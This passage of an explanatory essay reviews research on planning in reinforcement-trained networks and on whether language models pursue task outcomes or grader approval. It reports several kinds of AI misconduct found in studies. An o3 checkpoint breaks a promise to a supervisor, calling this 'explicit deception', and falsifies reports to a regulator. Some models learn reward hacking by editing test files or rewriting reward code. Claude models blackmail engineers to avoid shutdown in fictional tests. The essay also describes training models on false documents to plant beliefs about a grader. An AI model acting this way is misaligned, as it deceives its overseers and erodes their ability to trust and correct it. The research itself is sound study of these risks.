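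Obstacles produce negative activity, which spreads back along a route and erases it. This supports the claim that the network evaluates plans, because a bad ending can remove the beginning of a route. When two routes compete for the same box, the one with stronger activity suppresses the other.

The researchers then stopped some channels from carrying information from one moment to the next. Blocking the 59 channels that hold the plan reduced the network's success rate by 57.6%. Blocking the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%, while blocking 37 randomly chosen plan channels reduced it by 41.3%. Four more networks, trained separately, had the same main mechanisms.

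Training subtracted 0.1 from the network's reward for every step, so a short solution earned more than a long one. The activity in the plan channels does not seem to include this penalty. The network usually takes the shorter route only because that route links box and target first, and the researchers used this fact to make it take the longer one. Training also requires the network to estimate future reward, but the network probably does this by counting the active squares in the plan. On this account, the network forms its plan by connecting boxes to targets, not by seeking reward, and then estimates the reward from the plan.

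Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is a mesa-optimizer, a trained system that itself searches for ways to reach a goal. That seems right if spreading activity counts as search, and the activity does build candidate routes and reject some of them, as a search must. The network's design probably helped it learn to plan, because its layers match the grid and it updates several times per move. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a simplified version of *Pac-Man* and in a network of a different design that played Sokoban, but they leave open whether a general-purpose network would learn to plan in an arbitrary environment.

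The theoretical paper *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (2025) considers why a learner would ever take steps that change nothing outside it. It argues that such steps can put the learner into an internal state from which it will choose a better action. In the trap levels, for example, a few extra updates turn certain failure into probable success. If the penalty for each step of waiting had been larger than the reward for solving a puzzle, training would not have favoured waiting.

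### Foraging in a larger world

In Sokoban, the player sees the whole board. Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, tested model-free networks in a world of 96 by 96 squares, of which the network sees only 9 by 11 at a time. It has to find cows to eat and lakes to drink from, avoid predators, and sleep. It gets a reward of 0.5 on each step when its health, food, water and energy are all above half, and 0.3 when one drops below. This reward roughly imitates bodily needs, although engineers chose it.

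With their weights frozen, the networks explored new worlds in widening loops and later returned to food they had found, often by direct routes. They preferred places where they had eaten less, had met fewer predators and had seen more cows. The researchers could estimate a network's position 50 to 100 steps in the past or future from its internal activity, with better than chance accuracy.

The paper calls this planning-like behaviour and attributes it to model-free training, but the networks were also trained to predict their own position, not only to earn reward. In networks trained without position prediction, the researchers could no longer decode past or future positions above chance, and these networks did worse in large worlds. So reward alone apparently did not teach them to keep track of where they were.

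Decoding a future position is also weaker evidence of planning than the Sokoban interventions. If a network tends to walk in regular loops, its future position can be predicted from its present state even if it never compares two destinations. The choices between food patches are better evidence because they depended on remembered facts about each place, but a network could learn to weigh those facts without working out what would happen at either one.

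### What reinforcement adds to a language model

*Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) studies what reinforcement adds to a language model that has already learned by imitation. It treats planning as finding a route through a network of places. A tiny language model received a starting place and a target, and had to write out a valid route between them.

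They first considered a model that learns by imitating example routes. Under their assumptions, it ends up reproducing the frequencies in the examples. If three quarters of the examples that pass through place 5 on the way to place 9 go next to place 7, the model will go to place 7 three quarters of the time. If no example passes through place 5 on the way to place 9, its choice there could be anything, even if parts of different examples could be joined to make a route. The model has memorised which places tend to follow which, and does not combine the examples to find new routes.

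When policy-gradient training gives a reward of 1 for a correct route and 0 for a wrong one, each update is mathematically the same as imitating the correct routes the model has just written. The advantage is that the model keeps writing new routes during training, so it also learns from correct ones that were missing from the original examples. In the experiments, more imitation of the original examples made the model worse at finding routes between new pairs of places, while policy-gradient training made it better.

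The same training also reduced the variety of routes the model wrote. Variety kept falling even after the model reached 100% accuracy on the training pairs, until it wrote only one route per pair. Its accuracy on new pairs then declined. A penalty for moving away from the original model preserved variety but limited how accurate the model could become.

The researchers also tried Q-learning, a TD method that learns a value for each action. When the model received reward only for a complete correct route, it failed almost entirely. Illegal steps cost nothing in themselves, so the rule passed value back through them as readily as through legal ones, and every step short of the target ended up with the same value. The method worked when each illegal step brought a penalty and arrival at the target brought a reward. In theory, the model's score for a possible next place then approaches

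score = A + R − 1

where A is 1 if a direct link leads to that place, and R is 1 if the target is reachable from there. (For the target itself, the score is just A.) A useful step scores 1, a step that is illegal or leads nowhere helpful scores 0, and a step with both faults scores −1.

This model finds good routes, but it doesn't plan in the sense that Bush and colleagues require. It looks up two stored facts about each step, and never forms a whole route or compares routes. Like a successor representation, it would go wrong if a distant link closed. The theory therefore explains how reinforcement can improve a model's routes, but not how it could produce search. It also concerns a single-layer model and a world of about a hundred places, plus a small block-stacking puzzle, so it may be of little use for understanding what happens inside much larger models.

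### A TD-like signal without reward training

A dopamine-like signal inside a network does not prove that the network was trained by reward. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024) found such a signal in Llama 3 70B, a language model that had learned only to predict the next token of text.

The model played a simple, deterministic version of the two-step task. With a record of its earlier choices and rewards as input, it chose left or right twice per round for 30 rounds. It chose far better than chance and often found the best policy, though its weights never changed. A smaller version with 8 billion weights stayed near chance. A TD learner that included later rewards fit the large model's choices better than one that used only immediate reward, and a rule that only repeated earlier choices fit worse than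 random guessing.

The researchers then trained sparse autoencoders, small networks that re-describe the model's activity as features, only a few of which are active at once. In the 34th of the model's 80 blocks, one feature's activity correlated with the fitted learner's TD error at 0.58. This feature's activity jumped when a reward or a new place was unexpected, much as the firing of dopamine neurons does.

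A correlation of 0.58 is moderate, and it was the best match among many features, so it could be partly due to chance. But when the researchers switched the feature off, the model earned less and its choices looked less like a TD learner's. Switching off the least correlated feature in the same block did not change its choices in this way. This is a weak control, because a feature unrelated to the TD error may have had little to do with the task. A second experiment, in which the model had to predict another program's moves around a grid, gave a similar result with four features, each of which had a correlation of at least 0.75 with the TD error.

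A third experiment involved no reward. The model read a long series of names from a random walk around a hidden map and had to predict the next one. Its features resembled a successor representation and the TD errors used to learn one. This fits the idea that dopamine, too, may signal errors in predicting things other than reward. Predicting text well presumably requires a model to track how expectations change, and much of what people write is about hopes and disappointments.

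Similar signals appear in models trained by reward. In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) searched several language models, many of them trained by reward, for "value neurons", units whose activity predicts whether an answer will be correct. They called units "dopamine neurons" if they track how much each paragraph of an answer changes the chance of success. They measured that chance by having the model finish the answer many times from each point.

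In one model, silencing the top 1% of value neurons in a single early layer cut accuracy on maths problems from 75.2% to 37.0%, while silencing a random 1% made almost no difference. Silencing the value neurons barely affected answers to simple factual questions. Xu and colleagues call this evidence preliminary, partly because the chosen units may just have unusually large activity, which would make them important for many reasons. A unit that tracks the chance of a right answer also need not be part of any desire to get it right.

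A network can develop a TD-like signal by learning to predict text, so the signal is poor evidence about how a system was trained. Like a dopamine recording, it is also poor evidence about goals.

### Would a planner give up its target?

The Sokoban network has something close to knowledge of what its moves do, but goal-directed action also requires a current desire for the outcome. Putting a box on a target always earned reward in training, so a network that automatically plans routes whenever it sees boxes and targets would have done just as well as one that plans them because it values getting boxes onto targets.

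The network seems to plan automatically. When Bush and colleagues showed it boards with no player, it still formed routes from the boxes to the targets, although nothing could move the boxes. On some of these boards the plan later vanished, and the researchers could not explain why. Since a network can apparently plan how to reach a target even when planning is pointless, it might also keep planning if the target became harmful.

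A devaluation test is hard to run on such a network. Its only input is the board, so once its weights are frozen, it cannot learn that targets are no longer rewarded. If engineers resumed training and penalized pushing boxes onto targets, the network would no doubt stop doing so eventually, but so would a learner that stores only values.

The foraging networks would be easier to test because they receive their own hunger level as an input. An experimenter could switch that input from hungry to full and see whether the network turns away from a food patch it was approaching. Turning away would not prove that it plans, since the network was often hungry and often full during training and could have learned a separate response for each. The behaviour of the rats that approached the salt lever was so informative because they had never been short of sodium before.

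The test with 32 places comes closest. Wang and colleagues' network had learned what leads to what, and it changed course when the value of each place changed, even in arrangements it hadn't seen before. This shows that model-free training can produce a system that drops one target and pursues another as their values change. But the rewards in that task changed in every episode, so a network that kept heading for the last valuable place would have scored badly. Sokoban never required this flexibility, and there is no reason to assume that a network acquires it just by learning to plan.

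Good planning on new boards also doesn't establish which goal a network has learned. The Sokoban network still formed sensible plans when the board had five or six boxes and targets instead of the usual four. Taufeeque and colleagues even got their network, which had trained on 10 by 10 boards, to solve a 40 by 40 board after they strengthened the weights that extend its plans. These boards were larger or more crowded, but they contained the same kind of target. Suppose that every target, in training and on these boards, had been red. A network that plans to put boxes on targets would plan the same routes as one that plans to put them on anything red. Their plans would differ only on a board where some of the targets were blue.

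## Do reward-trained language models act for outcomes, or for reward?

We can know that a network plans without knowing what it plans for. The Sokoban network seems to connect boxes to targets without calculating how much reward each route will earn. A language model could be different, because its training text describes how engineers train language models, and it may infer that a program is scoring its answers. When it solves a maths problem, it might be trying to solve the problem or to get the score.

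### Why reward need not become the goal

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argues that training by reward will probably not produce a network whose main goal is reward. Turner defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that gets a lot of reward and would also reliably choose getting reward without finishing the task over finishing the task without reward.

Turner's main example is a person eating pizza with friends. The first bite triggers reward in the brain, which strengthens the thoughts and decisions that led to the bite, such as "the pizza shop is nearby". A thought like "this will activate my reward circuitry" becomes stronger only if the person had it and it helped lead to the bite. Similarly, the policy-gradient rule can strengthen whatever led to reward even if the network doesn't represent reward.

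Suppose someone trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin, and the robot learns what the button does. Turner sees no reason why it would try to press the button itself. Training has strengthened its responses to rubbish, but never a plan to get at the button. If the robot already wants rubbish in bins, it even has a reason to avoid the button, since pressing it would strengthen button-pressing and leave more rubbish on the floor.

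Turner argues that although training selects for high reward, it need not eventually produce something that pursues high reward. Evolution selected animals for leaving descendants, yet people mostly pursue other things. Selecting for reward also selects for anything that always accompanies it, such as reaching red objects if every target is red.

In 2022, engineers rewarded a game-playing agent for collecting a coin, but it learned to run to the right through the level instead (described in Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*). A network can therefore do well in training without pursuing what its engineers intended. This doesn't establish that the agent's goal was to reach the right-hand side, because it may only have had a strong tendency to run right.

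Turner also points to human behavior. A learning method guaranteed to find the most rewarding course of action would send people across the world to take cocaine. Real learning doesn't do this, because nobody tries every action. But Turner accepts that some people care strongly about reward, and guesses that most people would choose the pleasure of pizza without the pizza over pizza without the pleasure. Pleasure may not be the brain's teaching signal, however, and animals that have eaten their fill work less for food even when it produces the same dopamine response.

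### When a learner might come to aim at reward

In 2023 Turner added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, such as PPO. The original essay also acknowledges that starting from a pretrained language model changes what there is for reward to reinforce, an effect Turner had not yet tried to analyse. The argument is therefore least informative about reward-trained language models, which are now the main systems people want to apply it to.

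Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued in reply to Turner's essay that a learner with a good understanding of the world will usually get more reward by choosing whatever it expects to be rewarded than by trying to complete the task. Suppose a grader wrongly rejects two good answers in every hundred, and the model can tell which two. A model that gives only answers the grader will accept scores 100, two more than a model that simply gives good answers. Lukas Finnveden similarly argued that a model trained on human ratings can almost always score slightly higher by working out which answer a person will rate highest.

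Steve Byrnes doubted that a small advantage must be decisive, since other features of training might favour the model that gives good answers. He added that after a few early successes, a learner might come to want the finished task, the reward or both, and that it is hard to predict which. He claimed only that a trained agent won't *necessarily* try to maximize reward.

Some agents aim at reward by design, such as Turner's example of AIXI, a theoretical agent defined to choose whatever will bring the most reward. Model-free training can also produce a network that follows reward. In Wang and colleagues' simplest task, for example, only reward made one side better than the other, so a network had to track reward to do well.

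Language models may be in a similar position, because engineers train them on many kinds of task. Turner allows that thoughts about reward might grow stronger on every task, while thoughts specific to one task, such as solving mazes or writing sonnets, grow stronger only on that task. This seems the best reason to expect a language model to pay attention to its grader, the process that scores its answers. Turner's argument shows that reward need not become a network's goal, but experiments are needed to find out whether it has in a particular model.

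### Giving a model false beliefs about its grader

A model that aims to satisfy its grader behaves the same as one that aims to do what its users ask, as long as the grader rewards what users want. Højmark and colleagues, most of them at Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore test cases where the two aims conflict. They define reward-seeking as the extent to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards.

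The easiest method would be to state the grader's preference in the prompt, but models can recognise this as a test. In one case, a model chose the style that users preferred because it reasoned that graders would reward siding with users. Models can also disbelieve a claim in the prompt if it is too odd.

The researchers instead trained copies of each model on false documents, such as company style guides, training manuals and transcripts of meetings. For one copy, about 4,600 documents described a grader that preferred one coding style, and the same number described users who preferred the opposite style. A second copy learned the reverse. The documents described only what the grader and users preferred, not how AI models behaved, so the models had no behaviour to imitate. Both copies then wrote code, and the researchers calculated

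gap = rate of a style when the grader prefers it − rate of that style when the grader prefers the opposite

For example, Python programmers can build a list with a loop or a shorter expression called a list comprehension. If one copy uses comprehensions 70% of the time when the grader prefers them, and the other uses them 30% of the time when the grader prefers loops, the gap is 40 percentage points. A negative gap would mean the model sided with the users. The researchers ran the same test with OpenAI's leadership in place of the users, and with fictional European Union laws as a control.

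An earlier version of the experiment, with documents about only one party, failed. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law required comprehensions, concluded that the leadership would want to comply, and started using comprehensions. Similarly, a model that changed its style after reading documents about a grader might have done so to please somebody else. Describing two parties with opposite preferences makes this explanation less likely.

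To check the improved method, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights: one to please the grader, one the users and one the leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version had been trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users appeared to favour the grader slightly. The researchers think its training was too weak to overcome the original model's leaning towards the grader. That is plausible, but a method biased towards the grader could have produced the same result. A constant bias would matter less when comparing a model with an earlier version of itself.

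### Breaking a promise to a supervisor

Højmark and colleagues made that comparison with four checkpoints, or copies saved during training, of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The training run focused on capabilities and included no safety training, so the results don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released.

Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the average gap in favour of the grader grew as reward training went on, whether the other party was the users, the leadership or EU law. When the documents left out the grader and set two of the other parties against each other, the gap between those two changed comparatively little. The grader's gains were uneven, and on tasks that combined coding with an ethical dilemma, the researchers estimated only a 17% probability that the grader had gained on the users.

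They then turned to honesty. In one task, the model needed a file-editing tool to finish a program. To get access to the tool, it had to promise a supervisor never to use it. It could keep its promise and fail, or break its promise and finish the program. One set of false documents described a grader that rewarded finishing tasks at all costs and a leadership that demanded honesty. The other set reversed the two. The table shows how often the model broke its promise, in about 300 attempts for each percentage:

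| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any documents, so these figures don't show that false documents made an honest model dishonest. Documents describing a grader that rewarded finishing the task left the rate roughly unchanged. Documents describing a grader that rewarded honesty led the model to keep most of its promises, even though the leadership now wanted the task done. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents lowered the rate of broken promises well below its starting point. The researchers suspect that so much text about honesty made honesty more prominent in general.

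In one attempt, chosen by the researchers as an illustration, the late checkpoint wrote in its reasoning that the leadership treated broken promises as failures. It then considered whether the grader would accept an honest admission that it could not finish, concluded that the grader's tests would fail, and used the tool. In its reasoning, it called this "explicit deception". In a second task, a model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying reports to a regulator. The difference was again small at the early checkpoint and large at the late one.

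The researchers also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had rewarded for passing automatic tests of their code. Both had learned to cheat by editing the files that contained the tests, a form of what engineers call reward hacking. The table gives the average gap in the use of list comprehensions on short Python tasks:

| Model | Original | After reward-hacking training |
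|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

The false documents did not mention editing test files, and choosing a comprehension over a loop is unrelated to doing so. So gpt-oss-120b apparently learned something more general from the training than how to cheat on a test. The effect on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from another developer, was much smaller. On the promise-breaking tasks, its coding style moved only slightly towards the grader's preference or moved away from it.

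### Could something else explain the shift?

The late o3 checkpoint might simply have been better at remembering the documents. In the longest answers to ten of the task sets, it mentioned what it had learned from them about 11% of the time, compared with about 1% for the early checkpoint. When Højmark and colleagues counted only answers that recalled the preferences correctly, the gap still appeared to grow. But at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's answers on each of those ten sets qualified, and on some sets none did, which weakens the check.

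Alternatively, more training in programming may make a model think more about programming, which it may associate with graders more than with users or company leaders. The researchers suggest testing this by setting the grader against Python's official style guide, but they have not done so. The increase remained when they compared answers of similar length, so the late checkpoint probably did not shift only because it reasoned for longer.

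Training on the documents may also have changed the models in unintended ways, and the researchers didn't broadly compare each model's behaviour on unrelated questions before and after. Most of the tasks were short, and the evidence about changes during training comes from a single run. The researchers usually trained only one copy of a model on each set of documents. When they repeated one of these trainings five times, using a smaller model and an earlier method, the results varied by four to six points, far less than the 78-point difference in the promise task.

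The paper also reviews an experiment that did not rely on false documents, which gives a further reason to take the finding seriously. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, found internal activity in Claude Fable 5 that represented its grader. Shifting the model's activity away from this representation changed its behaviour and lowered its reward in training.

A reward-seeking model doesn't necessarily seek reward for its own sake. It might seek approval because it expects engineers to retrain it if it doesn't get approval, and Højmark and colleagues' definition covers both cases. Approval is also not quite the same as the number the training program uses to adjust the weights. There is good evidence that the late checkpoint based some of its choices on what it believed its grader would approve, but the experiments don't show why.

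### Which animal test does this resemble?

The experiment is more like a contingency test than outcome devaluation, because the false documents changed the model's belief about which action earned approval without changing how much approval was worth to it.

The test of the o3 checkpoints is stricter in one respect than the usual contingency test with rats, in which a learner that stores only values can gradually adjust. After the checkpoints learned about the new grader, nobody rewarded them for keeping or breaking promises. A stored value for using the file-editing tool would have been the same in both copies, so it could not explain why one copy used the tool so much more often.

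But the model might have learned a general routine of finding out what the grader likes and doing that. It could follow this routine automatically, without wanting approval. The only way to rule this out is to make approval worthless and see whether the model stops seeking it, and it is not obvious how to do that. One could train the model on documents in which the grader's scores no longer affect anything. A model that wanted approval in order to avoid retraining should then stop seeking it, but a model that wanted approval for its own sake would continue, as would one following a routine.

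### A devaluation test for a trained model

Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, propose a devaluation experiment for artificial agents. They want to know whether compulsions come from weak goal-directed control or from unusually strong habits. The experiment would go like this:

1. Researchers take identical copies of an agent and reward them for certain responses to certain cues. They train one copy briefly and another at length.
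2. They make one of the outcomes worthless, either by setting its reward to zero in a separate phase or by telling the agent that it no longer counts.
3. They present the cues again without feedback, as in the tests with rats.
4. They give the same test to an untrained copy that has only read a description of the training.

Suppose an agent earns blue tokens for one response and red tokens for another, and can exchange both for reward. Researchers then stop accepting blue tokens. An agent that has learned which response earns blue tokens, and values them only for the reward they can be exchanged for, should stop making that response at once, while an agent that stores only a value for each response should continue.

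Schulz and Scheuber work out what each explanation predicts for an agent that does carry on:

| | Weak goal-directed control | Strong habit |
|---|---|---|
| When it carries on | After brief and long training alike | Only after long training |
| Does it know which response earns which outcome? | Poorly | Yes |
| What happens if researchers silence the link from cue to response? | It still carries on | It stops |

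Closing the exchange makes blue tokens worthless only to an agent that wants reward. If training had made the agent want the tokens themselves, as Turner's robot wants rubbish in bins, it would keep collecting them and could look like it was acting from habit. Researchers could tell these apart by also stopping the response from producing tokens and letting the agent know. An agent that wanted the tokens would then have no reason to respond, but one acting from habit would keep responding.

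### Why one copy should only read about the training

A language model's training text probably includes many psychology textbooks, in which people and animals often keep doing what they have practised for a long time even after it has stopped being useful. The model might therefore persist because it is reproducing that pattern, an explanation that doesn't apply to rats.

Schulz and Scheuber illustrate the problem with an experiment in which GPT-4 scored higher on an anxiety questionnaire after reading about a traumatic event, and lower again after reading a relaxation text. They asked three models from other companies to predict how a person would score after reading the same texts. The models predicted both changes and their approximate size. We therefore can't tell from GPT-4's scores whether it was in something like an anxious state or was continuing the text in the expected way.

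When training has changed a model's weights, researchers have no single text to show to other models for a prediction. Schulz and Scheuber instead recommend using a "told copy", the same model before training, with an account of the training in its prompt. If the told copy also keeps responding for blue tokens, reading about the training is enough to produce the behaviour. If the told copy stops while the trained copy carries on, training must have done something that the description did not. This conclusion requires evidence that the told copy can use such a description, which researchers can check with a different task.

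A told copy can't rule out every influence of text. Reward might strengthen a character the model had already learned from text, such as a stubborn or obsessive person, and the model might then behave like that character. Schulz and Scheuber recommend testing for this separately, for instance by removing the internal activity that corresponds to the character.

According to Schulz and Scheuber, nobody has run this devaluation experiment. They reviewed 43 studies that used psychiatric terms for a machine or produced a comparable state in one, and found none that used a told copy. In a related experiment, Schulz trained 16 pairs of small language models. Both models in a pair took the same actions and received the same number of rewards, but only one model's rewards depended on its actions. In every pair, that model later learned a new task faster. This suggests that whether a language model's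 actions matter can affect it, but it doesn't show that the model acts for an outcome.

Denison and colleagues trained language models on a series of tasks in which they could get the reward without doing the work. In rare cases, the models later rewrote a mock-up of the code that calculated their reward, though nobody had trained them to do so. This is much closer to Turner's robot pressing its own button. These models too may have drawn on stories about machines that cheat, and Denison and colleagues did not run a told copy to check.

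The last row of the table would be the hardest to test, because researchers would have to disable a model's habits without damaging its knowledge of outcomes, and the two are probably entangled in present networks. In rats, experimenters could damage one region of the striatum and leave the other intact.

### Behaviour that depends on the setting

If a model had goals, we might expect them to affect its behaviour in many different situations. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic reports that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts (Lindsey 2026, in *Interpretability team priorities update*). This could suggest that training produces separate responses rather than lasting goals.

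Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, found that training had both narrow and broad effects. Earlier Claude models had sometimes misbehaved in fictional tests, for example by blackmailing engineers who were about to shut them down. Training a model on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining to misbehave in very similar situations lowered its rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. Examples in which the AI also explained its values lowered the rate to about 3%. But training on situations like those in the test didn't reduce misbehaviour in separate, more varied checks, which supports Lindsey's view.

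Another kind of training carried over much better. It used examples in which a *user* faced an ethical dilemma and the model could only give advice. These examples reduced misbehaviour in the original tests almost to zero, with about one twenty-eighth as much text as the largest set of examples that resembled the tests. The resulting model also did better in the separate checks. The quality of the advice mattered a lot. When the researchers skipped a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's statement of how it should behave, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%.

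Training on that statement and on stories about admirable AIs also helped, reducing blackmail from 65% to 19% in one experiment, although the stories were not about blackmail. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models trained on the same examples could adopt different values if they had first been trained on different documents about how they should behave. Most of these experiments used examples or documents instead of rewards, so they are better evidence about how widely the effects of training can generalize than about what reward does.

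Kutasov and colleagues also found that a Claude model misbehaved more often when the AI in the test had a different name. They think the model then treated the test as the start of a dramatic story and drew on fiction about AIs from its training. We wouldn't expect a change of name to make a settled goal disappear, though a person can also pursue one aim while acting in a play and another at home.

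However, behaviour that depends on context isn't necessarily a habit. A rat might press a lever for sucrose in only one box because it has learned that levers elsewhere do nothing. If it stops as soon as sucrose becomes disgusting, its pressing is goal-directed. Another rat might press every lever it finds, but if it keeps pressing after it has lost all interest in sucrose, its pressing is a habit.

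The same applies to the o3 checkpoints. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model may think about graders when it writes code but not in ordinary conversation, so they treat reward-seeking as a property of a model in a particular kind of task. Keeping promises in conversation would not show that a model breaks them out of habit when it writes code. To test this, researchers would have to change what breaking a promise achieves, or what that result is worth to the model, while it is writing code.
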